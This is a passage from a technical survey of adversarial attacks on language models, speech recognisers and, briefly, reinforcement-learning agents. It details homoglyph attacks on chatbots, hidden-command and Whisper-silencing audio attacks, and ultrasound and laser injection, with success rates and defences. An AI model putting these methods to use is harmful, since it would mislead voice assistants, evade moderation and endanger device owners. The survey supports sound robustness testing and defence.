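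Models that share a tokeniser often share other features. To isolate the tokeniser's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with the same design, mix of training text and starting values, but different tokenisers. Native speakers of five languages then rewrote simple questions with typos, missing accents, look-alike letters and other variations that occur in ordinary use. Nobody selected these variations to defeat a particular model.

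On average the models lost 24% of their accuracy. Losses ranged from 17% with the best tokeniser, TokenMonster, to 27% with the worst. TokenMonster has a small, entirely English vocabulary, but it limits how many ways the same word can appear as tokens. Decorative Unicode letters caused the largest average loss, 53%. The model with XGLM's tokeniser lost only 11% on them, because that tokeniser first converts styled letters to plain ones. As a result, it cannot represent or produce the styled forms.

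ByT5, which splits text into bytes, was among the models most robust to misspellings. Tao and colleagues found that a character-level model kept 70% of its score under random character noise, while comparable models with larger tokens kept 49% to 55%. These results seem to contradict Pruthi's finding that character-level models are fragile, but the models differ in age and design, and the tests differ too. Under random noise, a model faces one altered text, and small tokens limit the damage. An attacker tries hundreds of alterations and needs only one that works, so the greater variety of inputs to a character-level model becomes a weakness.

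### Keyboards and scripts

Random typos also do more harm in some languages than in others. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, simulated typing slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key, on the keyboards of 12 languages and tested 18 models. With typos in 10% of words, Gemma models lost 11.9% of their score in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, but 2.8% in French. In English their score rose by 2.0%, which suggests that differences of a few per cent mean little.

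Typos reduced performance most in mathematical reasoning and had fairly little effect on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Realistic typos also did less harm than arbitrary letter changes. When 40% of words contained typos, a Gemma model with four billion parameters solved 42.7% of mathematics problems if the typos were realistic and 26.0% if they were arbitrary, probably because its training text had contained many realistic typos.

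Korean allows a type of typing error that English lacks. Its writers type individual letters, called jamo, which the computer assembles into syllable blocks, so ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ form 감. If the typist misses the last key, the result is 가, another valid syllable. If two keys are typed in the wrong order, the block may split into separate letters. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, placed such errors at random in exam questions. The models' accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points, while deleting spaces between words had almost no effect.

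Correcting the text first did not reliably help, because the correction program missed wrong syllables that were valid and sometimes changed the meaning of badly damaged questions. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy, but on clean questions as well. For one model, A.X-3.1-Light, the gap between clean questions and questions with transposed letters widened from 3.3 to 5.0 points.

### Have larger models solved the problem?

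The table gives the share of its normal score that each model lost. No attacker chose the changes in any row.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| One token per character, Qwen3 (Zhuo and colleagues) | 59% (0.6 billion parameters) | 3% (32 billion) |
| One token per character, Llama 3.1 (Zhuo and colleagues) | 16% (8 billion) | 6% (70 billion) |
| Keyboard typos, Gemma 3 (Zhao and colleagues) | 9.9% (1 billion) | 3.7% (12 billion) |
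| Keyboard typos, Qwen3 (Zhao and colleagues) | 5.7% (1.7 billion) | 5.7% (8 billion) |
| Mixed natural variations (Altıntaş and colleagues) | 26% (0.3 billion) | 22% (7 billion) |
| Transposed Korean letters, EXAONE 3.5 (Lee and Lee) | 8% (2.4 billion) | 12% (7.8 billion) |

The first three rows support the claim that size helps, and the last three give it little or no support. The results disagree partly because the studies cover different ranges of sizes. Most of Qwen3's improvement in the first row occurs below four billion parameters, so a comparison between 2.4 and 7.8 billion could easily miss it. The mixed variations include missing accents and decorative letters as well as typos, and Altıntaş and colleagues report that noise such as typos was the exception to the flat trend. Korean letter errors may be harder because they break the syllables the tokeniser depends on. Lee and Lee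 also tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, and both still lost more accuracy from letter errors than from missing spaces.

An attacker who searches for the worst edit, as HotFlip does, can do more damage than such noise. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) chose their changes to mislead ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The chatbots could still answer a well-known textbook question after look-alikes had replaced nearly all its characters and made it hard for people to read. The team then changed the question to ask about the product of 7x and y, and replaced only the 7 with a look-alike the chatbots did not recognise. ChatGPT left out the 7 and proved the familiar statement about x and y.

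That error is mild because the statement is true with or without the 7, but a lost digit in a calculation would change the answer. Larger models can often repair a damaged word from the rest of the sentence, but the surrounding text may not indicate what a damaged price, dose or account number was. A more dependable remedy for look-alike characters is to convert them before the text reaches the tokeniser, using lists of confusable characters. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) notes that the Unicode Consortium publishes such lists.

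## Changes to a sound file: misleading speech recognition without being noticed

With sound, unlike text, attackers can follow the gradient as they do with images. But a speech recogniser returns a whole sentence instead of one label, and even a numerically small change can be easy to hear. Most researchers feed the altered file to the recogniser without playing it through a loudspeaker.

### From waveform to transcript

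A speech recogniser commonly receives audio as 16,000 measurements per second, each stored as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, so a five-second clip is a list of 80,000 numbers. Many recognisers cut this list into short frames and calculate how much energy each frame has at each frequency, producing a spectrogram. Others, such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, learn their own features from the raw waveform. A neural network processes the frames, and a decoder turns its output into text.

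Recognisers trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) label every frame. DeepSpeech, an early example, divides each second into 50 frames and gives every letter, the space and a "blank" a probability in each frame. The decoder merges repeated labels and then removes the blanks, so "nn–oo", where "–" is the blank, becomes "no". The blank also allows double letters, because "b–b" becomes "bb" while "bb" becomes "b". Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT work the same way.

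Sequence models generate the transcript one token at a time. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, converts up to 30 seconds of sound into a spectrogram, which an encoder turns into features. Its decoder then predicts each token from the features and the tokens it has already generated. If noise hides a word, the rest of the sentence can help the decoder predict it.

### Controlling a sentence and its timing

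A targeted attack on a speech recogniser normally counts as successful only if the transcript exactly matches the sentence the attacker chose. If an attack got each character of a 60-character sentence right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would produce the whole sentence only about 30% of the time.

The attacker must also decide when each letter should occur. Even in three frames, a CTC model can spell "no" in five ways: "nno", "noo", "n–o", "–no" and "no–". In one second of 50 frames, a ten-letter word without double letters has about 4.2 quadrillion such alignments. The CTC loss takes all of them into account:

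loss = −log (sum, over all alignments of the target sentence, of the product of the frame probabilities).

A standard algorithm computes this sum without listing the alignments. The loss also has a gradient, and *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) points out that this lets an attacker work on every character at every moment of the recording.

An untargeted attack is much easier than a targeted one but may achieve little, since even a misspelled word in the transcript counts as an error. Researchers therefore score untargeted attacks by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken.

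### Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech

The first attack that could turn any recording into any sentence came from Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. Earlier targeted attacks had either synthesised new sounds or reached only sentences that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner had full access to Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech and adapted their image attack to solve

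minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ at most τ,

where t is the target sentence. Whenever the attack succeeds, they lower τ and continue until they find no further solution.

They measure loudness in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. The distortion is

20 · log₁₀ (largest value in δ ÷ largest value in x),

which is an L-infinity norm relative to the loudest point of the recording. A negative value means that the perturbation is quieter than the original. At −31 dB the ratio is 10^(−31/20), or about 0.028, so the perturbation peaks at 2.8% of the speech's amplitude. If the loudest measurement in the speech is 10,000, no measurement changes by more than about 280.

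The attack succeeded for all ten target sentences on each of 100 recordings, with an average distortion of −31 dB. The distortion varied widely between recordings, from −15 dB (18% of the peak) to −45 dB (0.6%). Other goals needed more or less distortion:

| Goal | Mean distortion | Share of the original's peak amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen sentence, improved loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
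| 50 characters per second, the maximum | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Classical music transcribed as a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech transcribed as nothing | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The improved loss holds constant the timing found by the first attack and stops optimizing letters that are already right. The resulting examples work reliably only if the decoder takes the most likely label in each frame. A decoder that compares several alignments often returns a sentence that is close to the target but not identical.

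Silencing speech took the least distortion, which may explain why long recordings were easier to attack than short ones. A long recording contains more sounds, so the attacker can suppress the unwanted ones and keep those that fit the target.

A single gradient step, which is often enough for images, could cause misspellings but could not produce a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the spectrogram calculation and the many steps of the recurrent network, which make the output far from linear in the input. Random noise too weak to affect the transcription of ordinary speech also destroyed the target transcript. Making the adversarial examples withstand such noise required about 10 dB more distortion, which is roughly triple the amplitude.

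### Sounds that hide other sounds

Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. But the limit is the same throughout the recording, so a faint hiss that nobody would hear during a loud vowel may be obvious in the pause after it.

A loud sound raises the level that other sounds at nearby frequencies must reach before a person can hear them, an effect hearing researchers call masking. For example, a tone at 1,000 hertz can hide a quieter one at 1,100 hertz but not an equally quiet one at 5,000 hertz. A loud sound can also hide quieter ones just before or after it, as *Disappeared Command* (2022) notes. MP3 compression uses masking to discard parts of a recording that listeners would not hear.

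Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the MP3 model to decide where to put a perturbation. They attacked Kaldi, a recogniser of an older design in which a neural network estimates the probability of speech sounds and a separate search finds the best word sequence. The attack has three steps:

1. Calculate a hearing threshold for every moment and frequency of the original recording.
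2. Find the timing of the target sentence that best fits the recording.
3. Follow the gradient, but scale each change by the room left below the threshold. Where the perturbation has used up that room, the change becomes zero.

Strict thresholds made the attack difficult, so the team allowed a perturbation to exceed them by a set number of decibels. The table shows the effect of each step on 70 recordings when the perturbation could exceed the thresholds by up to 20 dB. The word error rate here compares the transcript with the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means a successful attack.

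| Version | Word error rate | Average excess over the hearing thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing thresholds | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| Hearing thresholds | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Hearing thresholds and best timing | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

Masking therefore made the attack quieter but less reliable, and better timing restored some of the reliability. More computation also helped. With up to 5,000 steps per attempt and a generous leeway of 40 dB, a factor of 100 in amplitude, 98 of 100 attempts on speech succeeded. The attack worked best at no more than four speech sounds per second, well below the pace of normal speech, so a long command needs a long recording.

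Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put masking directly into the loss. Their target was Lingvo, a sequence model. To the usual loss they added a penalty for audible sound:

average over frequencies k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0),

where p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k and θ(k) is the level that the original recording can hide. If the recording hides everything below 45 dB at some frequency, a perturbation of 40 dB there costs nothing and one of 52 dB costs 7.

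Minimising both terms from the start did not work well, so the team split the attack into two stages. It first looked for a small perturbation under an L-infinity limit, as Carlini and Wagner had done. It then removed that limit and reduced only the audible part, raising the weight of the penalty while the attack succeeded and lowering it when the attack failed. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as the attacker intended, although it had transcribed only 58.6% of the sentences in the unaltered recordings without any mistake. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) later included the hearing model from the first step, together with simulated room echoes.

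### What listeners noticed

Qin and colleagues played 100 of their examples to people recruited online, along with examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method for the same sentences. Each person wore headphones, could replay the clips as often as they liked, and answered one of three questions.

| Question | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's method | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
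| Which of two clips is more natural? (chose the original) | – | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? (yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Listeners asked to pick the original from a pair of clips would be right half the time if they heard no difference. They did better than chance on this test, but people who heard only one clip could hardly tell the masked examples from clean speech. The single-clip test is closer to a real attack, because the victim seldom has the original for comparison.

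Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests in a soundproofed room. In one, 22 people transcribed recordings and got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered versions. Nobody picked out the hidden sentence or recognised any speech in the perturbation alone, so the altered recordings still had the same correct transcript. In the other test, people rated sound quality with the original available. They preferred examples made with hearing thresholds to those made without, but usually rated the original highest. For a birdsong recording, however, many listeners gave the altered versions nearly the same score as the original.

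These results show that a norm is a poor measure of audibility, because where the noise occurs can matter more than how much there is. Schönherr's group calculated the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the total energy of the recording with that of the perturbation. Examples with no leeway contained more noise by this measure than those with 20 dB of leeway (19.4 dB against 21.8 dB), yet less of it lay above the hearing thresholds. Listeners also rated them slightly higher, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

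A hearing model is limited because it must assume a playback volume. Both teams set the loudest part of the recording at about 95 dB, and someone who plays it louder may hear sounds that the model treats as too faint to hear. A norm doesn't depend on volume and remains useful for comparing attacks on the same recording. But a tester who claims that nobody will notice a perturbation needs to check this with human listeners.

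### Silencing Whisper with one short sound

Whisper's decoder begins with special tokens for the start of the transcript, the language and the task (transcription or translation). It then writes text until it produces an end-of-text token. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) looks for a sound that makes the decoder produce this end token before any text, which leaves the transcript empty. Such a sound could get hate speech past automatic moderation, or protect a private conversation from automatic transcription.

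The attacker has to control only one token instead of a whole sentence. That makes a universal perturbation feasible, in this case a fixed sound s:

maximise over s: product, over all training recordings x, of P(first token is the end token | s followed by x).

The sound lasts 0.64 seconds (10,240 measurements), and the attacker puts it before the speech rather than over it. No measurement may exceed 2% of the maximum amplitude. Training took 0.5 to 8.5 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the model's size.

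The sound made eight versions of Whisper return an empty transcript for between 97.8% and 99.7% of new audiobook recordings, whereas random noise of the same length did so for none. For TED talks, BBC broadcasts and recordings by volunteers, the figure was at least 92.4%. The recordings that still produced text were mostly long, and their transcripts became much shorter. When Whisper translated speech instead of transcribing it, the sound still worked on the smallest model but produced empty output for only 10.5% of French recordings on the medium one.

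Raina and colleagues call the sound imperceptible because it is short and weaker than speech. They support this with spectrograms rather than a listening test, and they expect the sound to resemble static. A listener may well hear a burst of static before the speech but would have little reason to suspect an attack.

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, August 2025) re-examined the attack and found that the sound could be quieter. On the two small English-only models tested, the sound still silenced at least 97.9% of recordings at a quarter of its original amplitude. At an eighth, it silenced 74.2% for the tiny model and 9.4% for the small one. When the sound was placed half a second into the recording, it silenced only 0.5% for the tiny model and 8.2% for the small one.

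They also relaxed the goal, requiring the end token within the first few tokens instead of immediately. With a 0.4-second sound, this raised the share of empty transcripts on the tiny model from 80.4% to 97.9%. On the small model the training did not converge, so it is unclear whether the relaxed goal helps in general.

### A filter as a defence

Audio with 16,000 measurements per second can contain frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. Most of the information in speech lies well below that, so Wong and Shen tried a low-pass filter, which weakens sound above a chosen frequency. On the tiny model, a filter at 7,000 hertz reduced the share of silenced recordings from 100% to 35% and barely affected ordinary transcription. A filter at 7,500 hertz made almost no difference. A filter at 5,000 hertz removes more of the attacker's sound, but it left 55% of recordings silenced.

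Oddly, a stronger filter protected less, and most experiments were run only once. The word error rates are also hard to interpret, because the tiny model got 57% of words wrong without any attack or filter, compared with 5.4% in Raina's tests on a later release of the same collection of talks. The share of empty transcripts is a safer measure.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later supported the basic finding. With a low-pass filter applied to Whisper-small, the word error rate under the silencing attack fell from 99.5% to 7.5%, close to the 6.5% for filtered speech without an attack. In both studies, however, the attackers prepared their sound without the filter. An adaptive attacker could include the filter in the training and concentrate the sound in the frequencies that pass through. This has not been tested, so the filter is only known to work against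 attacks prepared without it.

### Do attacks transfer between recognisers?

Raina's sound does not transfer even within the Whisper family. A version made for the tiny model silenced no recordings on the base, small or medium models. The team attributes this to the end token, which corresponds to no real sound. Every model has to represent the word "zoo" in a way that fits how people say it, but two models can represent the end token differently. Training the sound on several models at once helped only partly. One sound trained on four models silenced over 95% of recordings on two of them and none on the other two.

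Attacks that only aim to cause errors are more likely to transfer between models, because any wrong transcript counts as a success. But two papers from June 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether such attacks transfer between CTC models and Whisper.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, attacked the recognition of live speech. Their program uses the first one to four seconds of speech and a language model to predict the next words, then generates noise to add to three seconds of the speech that follows. Noise made for wav2vec 2.0 raised that model's word error rate from about 2% to as much as 35.6%. The same noise led to an error rate of up to 19.1% on HuBERT, the other CTC model, and had almost no effect on Whisper-small.

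Liao and colleagues worked in the other direction, from Whisper to CTC models, and altered speech features rather than adding noise. They used a model called WavLM to convert a recording into features, changed the features to mislead Whisper-small, and turned them back into speech with a vocoder, a network that generates sound. These recordings misled both CTC models.

| | Xie and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
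|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT (CTC) | Whisper-small |
| Target of the other design | Whisper-small | HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 (CTC) |
| Goal | Any errors | Any errors |
| Change | Noise added to three seconds | Features of the whole recording, then resynthesis |
| Limit | Noise energy 1% of speech energy | Features change by up to 10% |
| Highest word error rate on the surrogate | 35.6% | 75.4% |
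| Word error rate on the other design | At most 5.3% (about 4% without attack) | 39.8% and 42.1% |

The goals are the same, so the type of change probably explains much of the difference. Liao's group also tested several attacks that add noise to the waveform, and most of those made on Whisper-small transferred poorly to the CTC models. In both papers, then, added noise seldom transfers between the designs. Xie's group obtained the same result with a universal perturbation and with a version that used the recogniser's transcript of the coming words, so poor predictions by the language model were not the cause.

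Noise made for one model can exploit details of how that model processes the waveform, and another model may process it differently. Features that describe speech sounds are more likely to matter to every recogniser. Liao may also have succeeded because WavLM learned from speech in much the same way as HuBERT, so changes to WavLM's features may also disturb HuBERT's. An attack through features unrelated to HuBERT's would test this.

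Xie's attack was also more limited. It altered only three seconds, and Whisper could use the clean speech on both sides to compensate. Liao's attacker had the whole recording in advance and could change all of it. Neither team tested Whisper on resynthesised speech made using a CTC model, so it remains unknown whether attacks transfer equally easily in both directions.

Unlike faint noise, resynthesis could change the words themselves. When Liao's group asked ten volunteers to transcribe the altered recordings, the volunteers got only 5.47% of words wrong. They could not tell the altered version from the original in 86% of pairs, and noticed no significant distortion in 92% of clips heard alone. Automatic quality scores fell only slightly, for example from 3.07 to 2.95 on one common scale. Resynthesis without an attack left Whisper's word error rate at 6.6%, so the vocoder alone did not cause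 Whisper's errors on the attacked recordings.

Xie's group limited the noise by its energy, which does not measure audibility, and reported no comparable listening test, so the two attacks cannot be compared at equal noticeability. But in its own comparison, Liao's group allowed the noise attacks to reduce the quality score to 2.5, below the scores of its resynthesised speech, and most still failed to transfer to other recognisers. A tester who cannot inspect a recogniser should therefore try resynthesised speech as well as added noise, because noise developed on a recogniser of a different design may fail even when the target is easy to mislead.

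## Sound through loudspeakers, rooms and microphones

When Qin and colleagues passed their altered recordings for the recogniser Lingvo through a simulated room, none of them worked. An attacker who wants to reach a smart speaker on a kitchen shelf has to play the sound aloud, and it changes at every stage on the way to the recogniser:

- A small loudspeaker reproduces low notes weakly and adds electronic noise.
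- Walls and furniture return echoes, which overlap with the direct sound.
- Voices, traffic and appliances drown out the quiet parts.
- The microphone strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, in a way that differs between devices.
- Compression, for instance by a video website, can remove a perturbation that relies on masking.

Room acoustics affect ordinary speech much less. In Qin's simulated rooms, Lingvo's word error rate on unaltered speech rose from 4.5% to 15.4%.

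### What one echo does

If a loudspeaker produced a single click, the microphone would record the click and then its echoes. That recording, written as a list of numbers h, is the room impulse response. Any other sound x reaches the microphone as a sum of delayed copies of itself, an operation called convolution:

recorded(n) = h(0) · x(n) + h(1) · x(n − 1) + h(2) · x(n − 2) + …

Suppose that a perturbation consists of the four values 4, −4, 4, −4, and that the room returns one echo at half strength.

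| Echo arrives | What the microphone records |
|---|---|
| Never | 4, −4, 4, −4 |
| One measurement later | 4, −2, 2, −2, −2 |
| Two measurements later | 4, −4, 6, −6, 2, −2 |

The first echo halves most of the perturbation, and the second makes part of it 50% larger. At 16,000 measurements per second, sound travels only about two centimetres in the time between the two echoes, so moving the phone slightly could turn one case into the other. A slowly changing sound such as 4, 4, 4, 4 is less sensitive, because either echo makes it louder. Real rooms return thousands of echoes, which scramble the fine detail of a perturbation but leave speech intelligible.

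### Averaging over simulated rooms

An attacker rarely knows the exact impulse response of the target's room. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, the averaging method used for printed patches, with rooms in place of camera positions:

maximise over δ: average over rooms h of P(target sentence | x + δ convolved with h).

In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) describe a room by ten numbers. Nine give its dimensions and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. The tenth is the reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels, or to a thousandth of its amplitude. Their program draws a new room at random after every ten gradient steps. Qin and colleagues used 1,000 simulated rooms and tested the results in 100 others.

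On 100 recordings, Qin's method raised the success rate in unfamiliar simulated rooms from 0% to between 63% and 65%. But every listener heard noise in these recordings, while only 6% heard it in clean ones. When the team also used masking, 83% still heard noise and the success rate fell to about 50%. A perturbation that has to survive many rooms needs more energy, and the original sound masks less of it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples do not yet work fully when played through a real loudspeaker.

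### Tests with real loudspeakers

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, hid commands in songs, which an attacker could spread by radio or online video. They added random noise during the search, rather than simulating rooms, so that the commands would still work with different loudspeakers and microphones. They played the songs in a large meeting room, recorded them with an iPhone 6S 1.5 metres away, and gave the recordings to Kaldi, whose parameters they knew.

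The recognizer transcribed between 60% and 96% of the words as intended, depending on the command and the loudspeaker. This measure can overstate the attack's success, because a ten-word command with one wrong word scores 90% but may do nothing. The songs meant for playback were also much noisier than those meant only for files. The perturbation had about 70% of the song's energy, compared with at most 4% in the file versions.

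Schönherr and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the target sentence exactly. They placed the loudspeaker about three metres from the microphone and played each of 20 altered speech recordings five times. At best, five of the 20 produced the target sentence. When they used hearing thresholds to make the perturbation less audible, at most two did. When they lengthened the reverberation time from 0.42 to 0.65 seconds, the versions that had succeeded with five recordings succeeded with none. A version that took more of each room's echoes into account still succeeded with two, but it added more noise.

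Attackers gained no clear advantage from knowing the room. Across speech, music and birdsong, recordings prepared for the actual laboratory and those prepared for rooms in general each succeeded in six of 60 cases. The general versions had fewer wrong words on average, which Schönherr and colleagues take as evidence that an attacker does better without measuring the room, but the equal number of exact successes makes that conclusion doubtful.

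Both teams had full access to the recogniser. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil’s Whisper*, attacked commercial products whose models they could not inspect. They sent about 1,500 recordings to each company's transcription service, trained a surrogate model on the transcripts it returned, and searched for songs that misled both the surrogate and an unrelated public model. In 2019 they played these songs to Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo, and to an IBM service through a phone's microphone.

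| Test | Target | Distance | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Lingvo, full access | Simulated rooms | 100 recordings | 50–65% exact |
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi, full access | 1.5 m | 2 commands, 3 loudspeakers | 60–96% of words correct |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi, full access | About 3 m | 20 recordings, 5 plays each | At most 5 of 20 exact |
| Chen and colleagues | Commercial products, no access | 5 cm to 2 m | 50 commands, up to 30 plays each | 49 of 50 worked at least twice |

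The last result looks the strongest, but a recording needed only two successes in 30 plays to count. One that works a tenth of the time would have an 82% chance of passing. A separate comparison, at 5 to 15 centimetres, gives a better idea of reliability. Eight of Chen's recordings worked in 46 of 80 plays, while Yuan's songs, which had not been designed for unknown models, never worked on the same devices. When Chen and colleagues mixed a spoken command into the music at about the same relative loudness, it worked in nine of 80 plays, all with one command.

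### Few measurements on current assistants

The most relevant recent test, in *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), evaluated AudioShield, a universal perturbation that protects private speech by garbling its automatic transcript. The experimenters played each of ten recordings three times to each of three assistants and counted the best result. A recording counted as a success if the assistant got at least about half the characters wrong.

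| Assistant | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Amazon Alexa | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Apple Siri | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Liao and colleagues played 100 of their resynthesised recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered speech played the same way. They kept the volume fixed, pointed the microphone at the loudspeaker, and left other distances, rooms and noise levels to later work.

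Other recent work is less informative about assistants in ordinary homes. For *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), researchers recorded attacks on voice-identification models in a soundproof studio, with the microphone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) reports success rates above 37% for nearly all the misbehaviours it tested on commercial voice agents, but the researchers sent the agents audio files instead of playing the sound aloud. These studies show that altered speech can still cause errors after playback, but none of their tests shows a current home assistant obeying a hidden command played aloud.

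### Attacks on the microphone

Two well-known ways of giving a voice assistant secret commands work even when the recogniser makes no mistake. The first uses ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. Microphones slightly distort the sound that reaches them, and the distortion creates new frequencies. If tones of 25,000 and 27,000 hertz arrive together, the microphone may also produce a tone at the difference, 2,000 hertz, which is within the range of speech. An attacker can use this effect to make a spoken command appear in the recording without anyone in the room hearing it.

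In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang and colleagues tested 16 devices. The maximum attack distance ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres and varied widely even between devices running Siri, which points to hardware as the main cause of the variation. An iPhone 6 Plus resisted all the commands except the wake-up phrase, which worked at 2 centimetres. In parallel work, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports 100% success on an Android phone at three metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo at two. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), an array of ultrasonic loudspeakers extended the range to 7.6 metres.

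*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) used a laser instead of sound. Many small microphones respond to light as if it were sound, partly because light produces a current in the microphone's chip. The team made the microphone register speech by varying the beam's brightness in step with a recorded voice. They counted an attack as successful only if a device recognised every test command three times in a row. They controlled two smart speakers from 110 metres, the full length of their corridor, with the power of an ordinary laser pointer. Phones and tablets needed more power and worked only at 5 to 20 metres. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, though a closed window does not block the beam.

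A perfect recogniser, one that writes down exactly what a careful listener would hear in the microphone's recording, would separate these attacks from adversarial examples:

| Attack | What the recording contains | Would it fool a perfect recogniser? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered songs (Yuan, Chen) | A song with noise | No |
| Altered speech (Qin, Schönherr, Liao) | The original sentence, perhaps with noise | No |
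| AudioShield | The original sentence at lower quality | No, if people can still understand it |
| Ultrasound | A spoken command | Yes |
| Laser light | A spoken command | Yes |

In the last two cases, the recogniser correctly transcribes the signal it receives, so adversarial training cannot remove the weakness. The attack has to be stopped before it reaches the recogniser, for example by a microphone that suppresses ultrasound or a cover that keeps light off the microphone's chip. Software can also look for traces that the injection leaves in the recording, but this means checking where the sound came from, which is a separate task from transcription.

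The distinction is less clear when a hidden command is loud enough to understand. When people first heard Chen's simple mixtures of music and speech, 43% recognised more than half of the command. A perfect recogniser would also transcribe those words, so the assistant would need another way to reject the command. Requiring proof of identity before opening a door would help against all these attacks, but Sugawara and colleagues found that many devices had no such check or let an attacker keep guessing the PIN.

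### Are these attacks impractical?

Sceptics argue that a physical audio attack needs a nearby loudspeaker, a quiet room and knowledge of the model, and that people would hear it anyway.

Most attacks on the recogniser were demonstrated within three metres, which supports the objection about distance. But the attacker does not have to be present. Yuan and colleagues broadcast a song containing the hidden command "open the door" over a simulated radio station, and phones running a commercial voice-input program recognised the command from the radio. The laser attack removes the distance limit but needs a clear line of sight.

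Noise is a more serious obstacle, and researchers have tested it less. Yuan and colleagues left changing background noise out of their model, reasoning that even a real command may fail in a loud restaurant. Chen's team played its songs at 65 to 75 decibels over background noise of about 50. In the ultrasound tests, an Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise but only 30% of the time with street noise. An attacker can compensate by repeating the command. Of Chen's 50 commands, 38 succeeded more than one time in three. At a one-in-three success rate, five independent plays have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

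Attackers did not need to know the model behind the speech products of 2019, since 1,500 queries were enough to build a useful surrogate. But what attackers learn about a product can become outdated. Recordings that worked on Siri in January 2019 no longer worked reliably from July. By then, only one of eight songs with a plainly spoken command worked, so Chen and colleagues suspect that Apple had made Siri ignore speech over music.

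When an attack is played aloud, hiding the words from listeners is much easier than hiding the perturbation. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) still describes such attacks as typically detectable by ear. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the playback versions of Yuan's songs, but nobody identified a command in the songs, and many blamed the loudspeaker or the radio for the noise. Only 17.5% of listeners considered Chen's songs normal, though nobody recognised more than half of a command at the first hearing.

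The sceptics are therefore right to doubt attacks on a single chosen victim in an ordinary room, where the attacker gets few attempts and cannot control the noise or the position of the device. But a song broadcast to 100,000 devices would still trigger 1,000 of them if it worked on only 1%. The 2019 tests make such an attack plausible against the assistants of that time, but there are too few recent measurements to estimate the success rate against today's.

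## False observations over time: attacking what an agent sees

A reinforcement-learning agent's actions affect what it sees next, so testers have to follow the effects of an attack through the whole episode. A speech recogniser, by contrast, can get one sentence wrong and still transcribe the next correctly, because its transcripts do not affect what people say.

### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

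- States are the situations the environment can be in, such as a car's position and speed.
- Actions are the agent's options.
- Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after a given action in a given state.
- Rewards are the points the agent receives at each step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as

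r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that arrives 50 steps from now counts as about 60. The value of a state is the average return the agent can expect from there.

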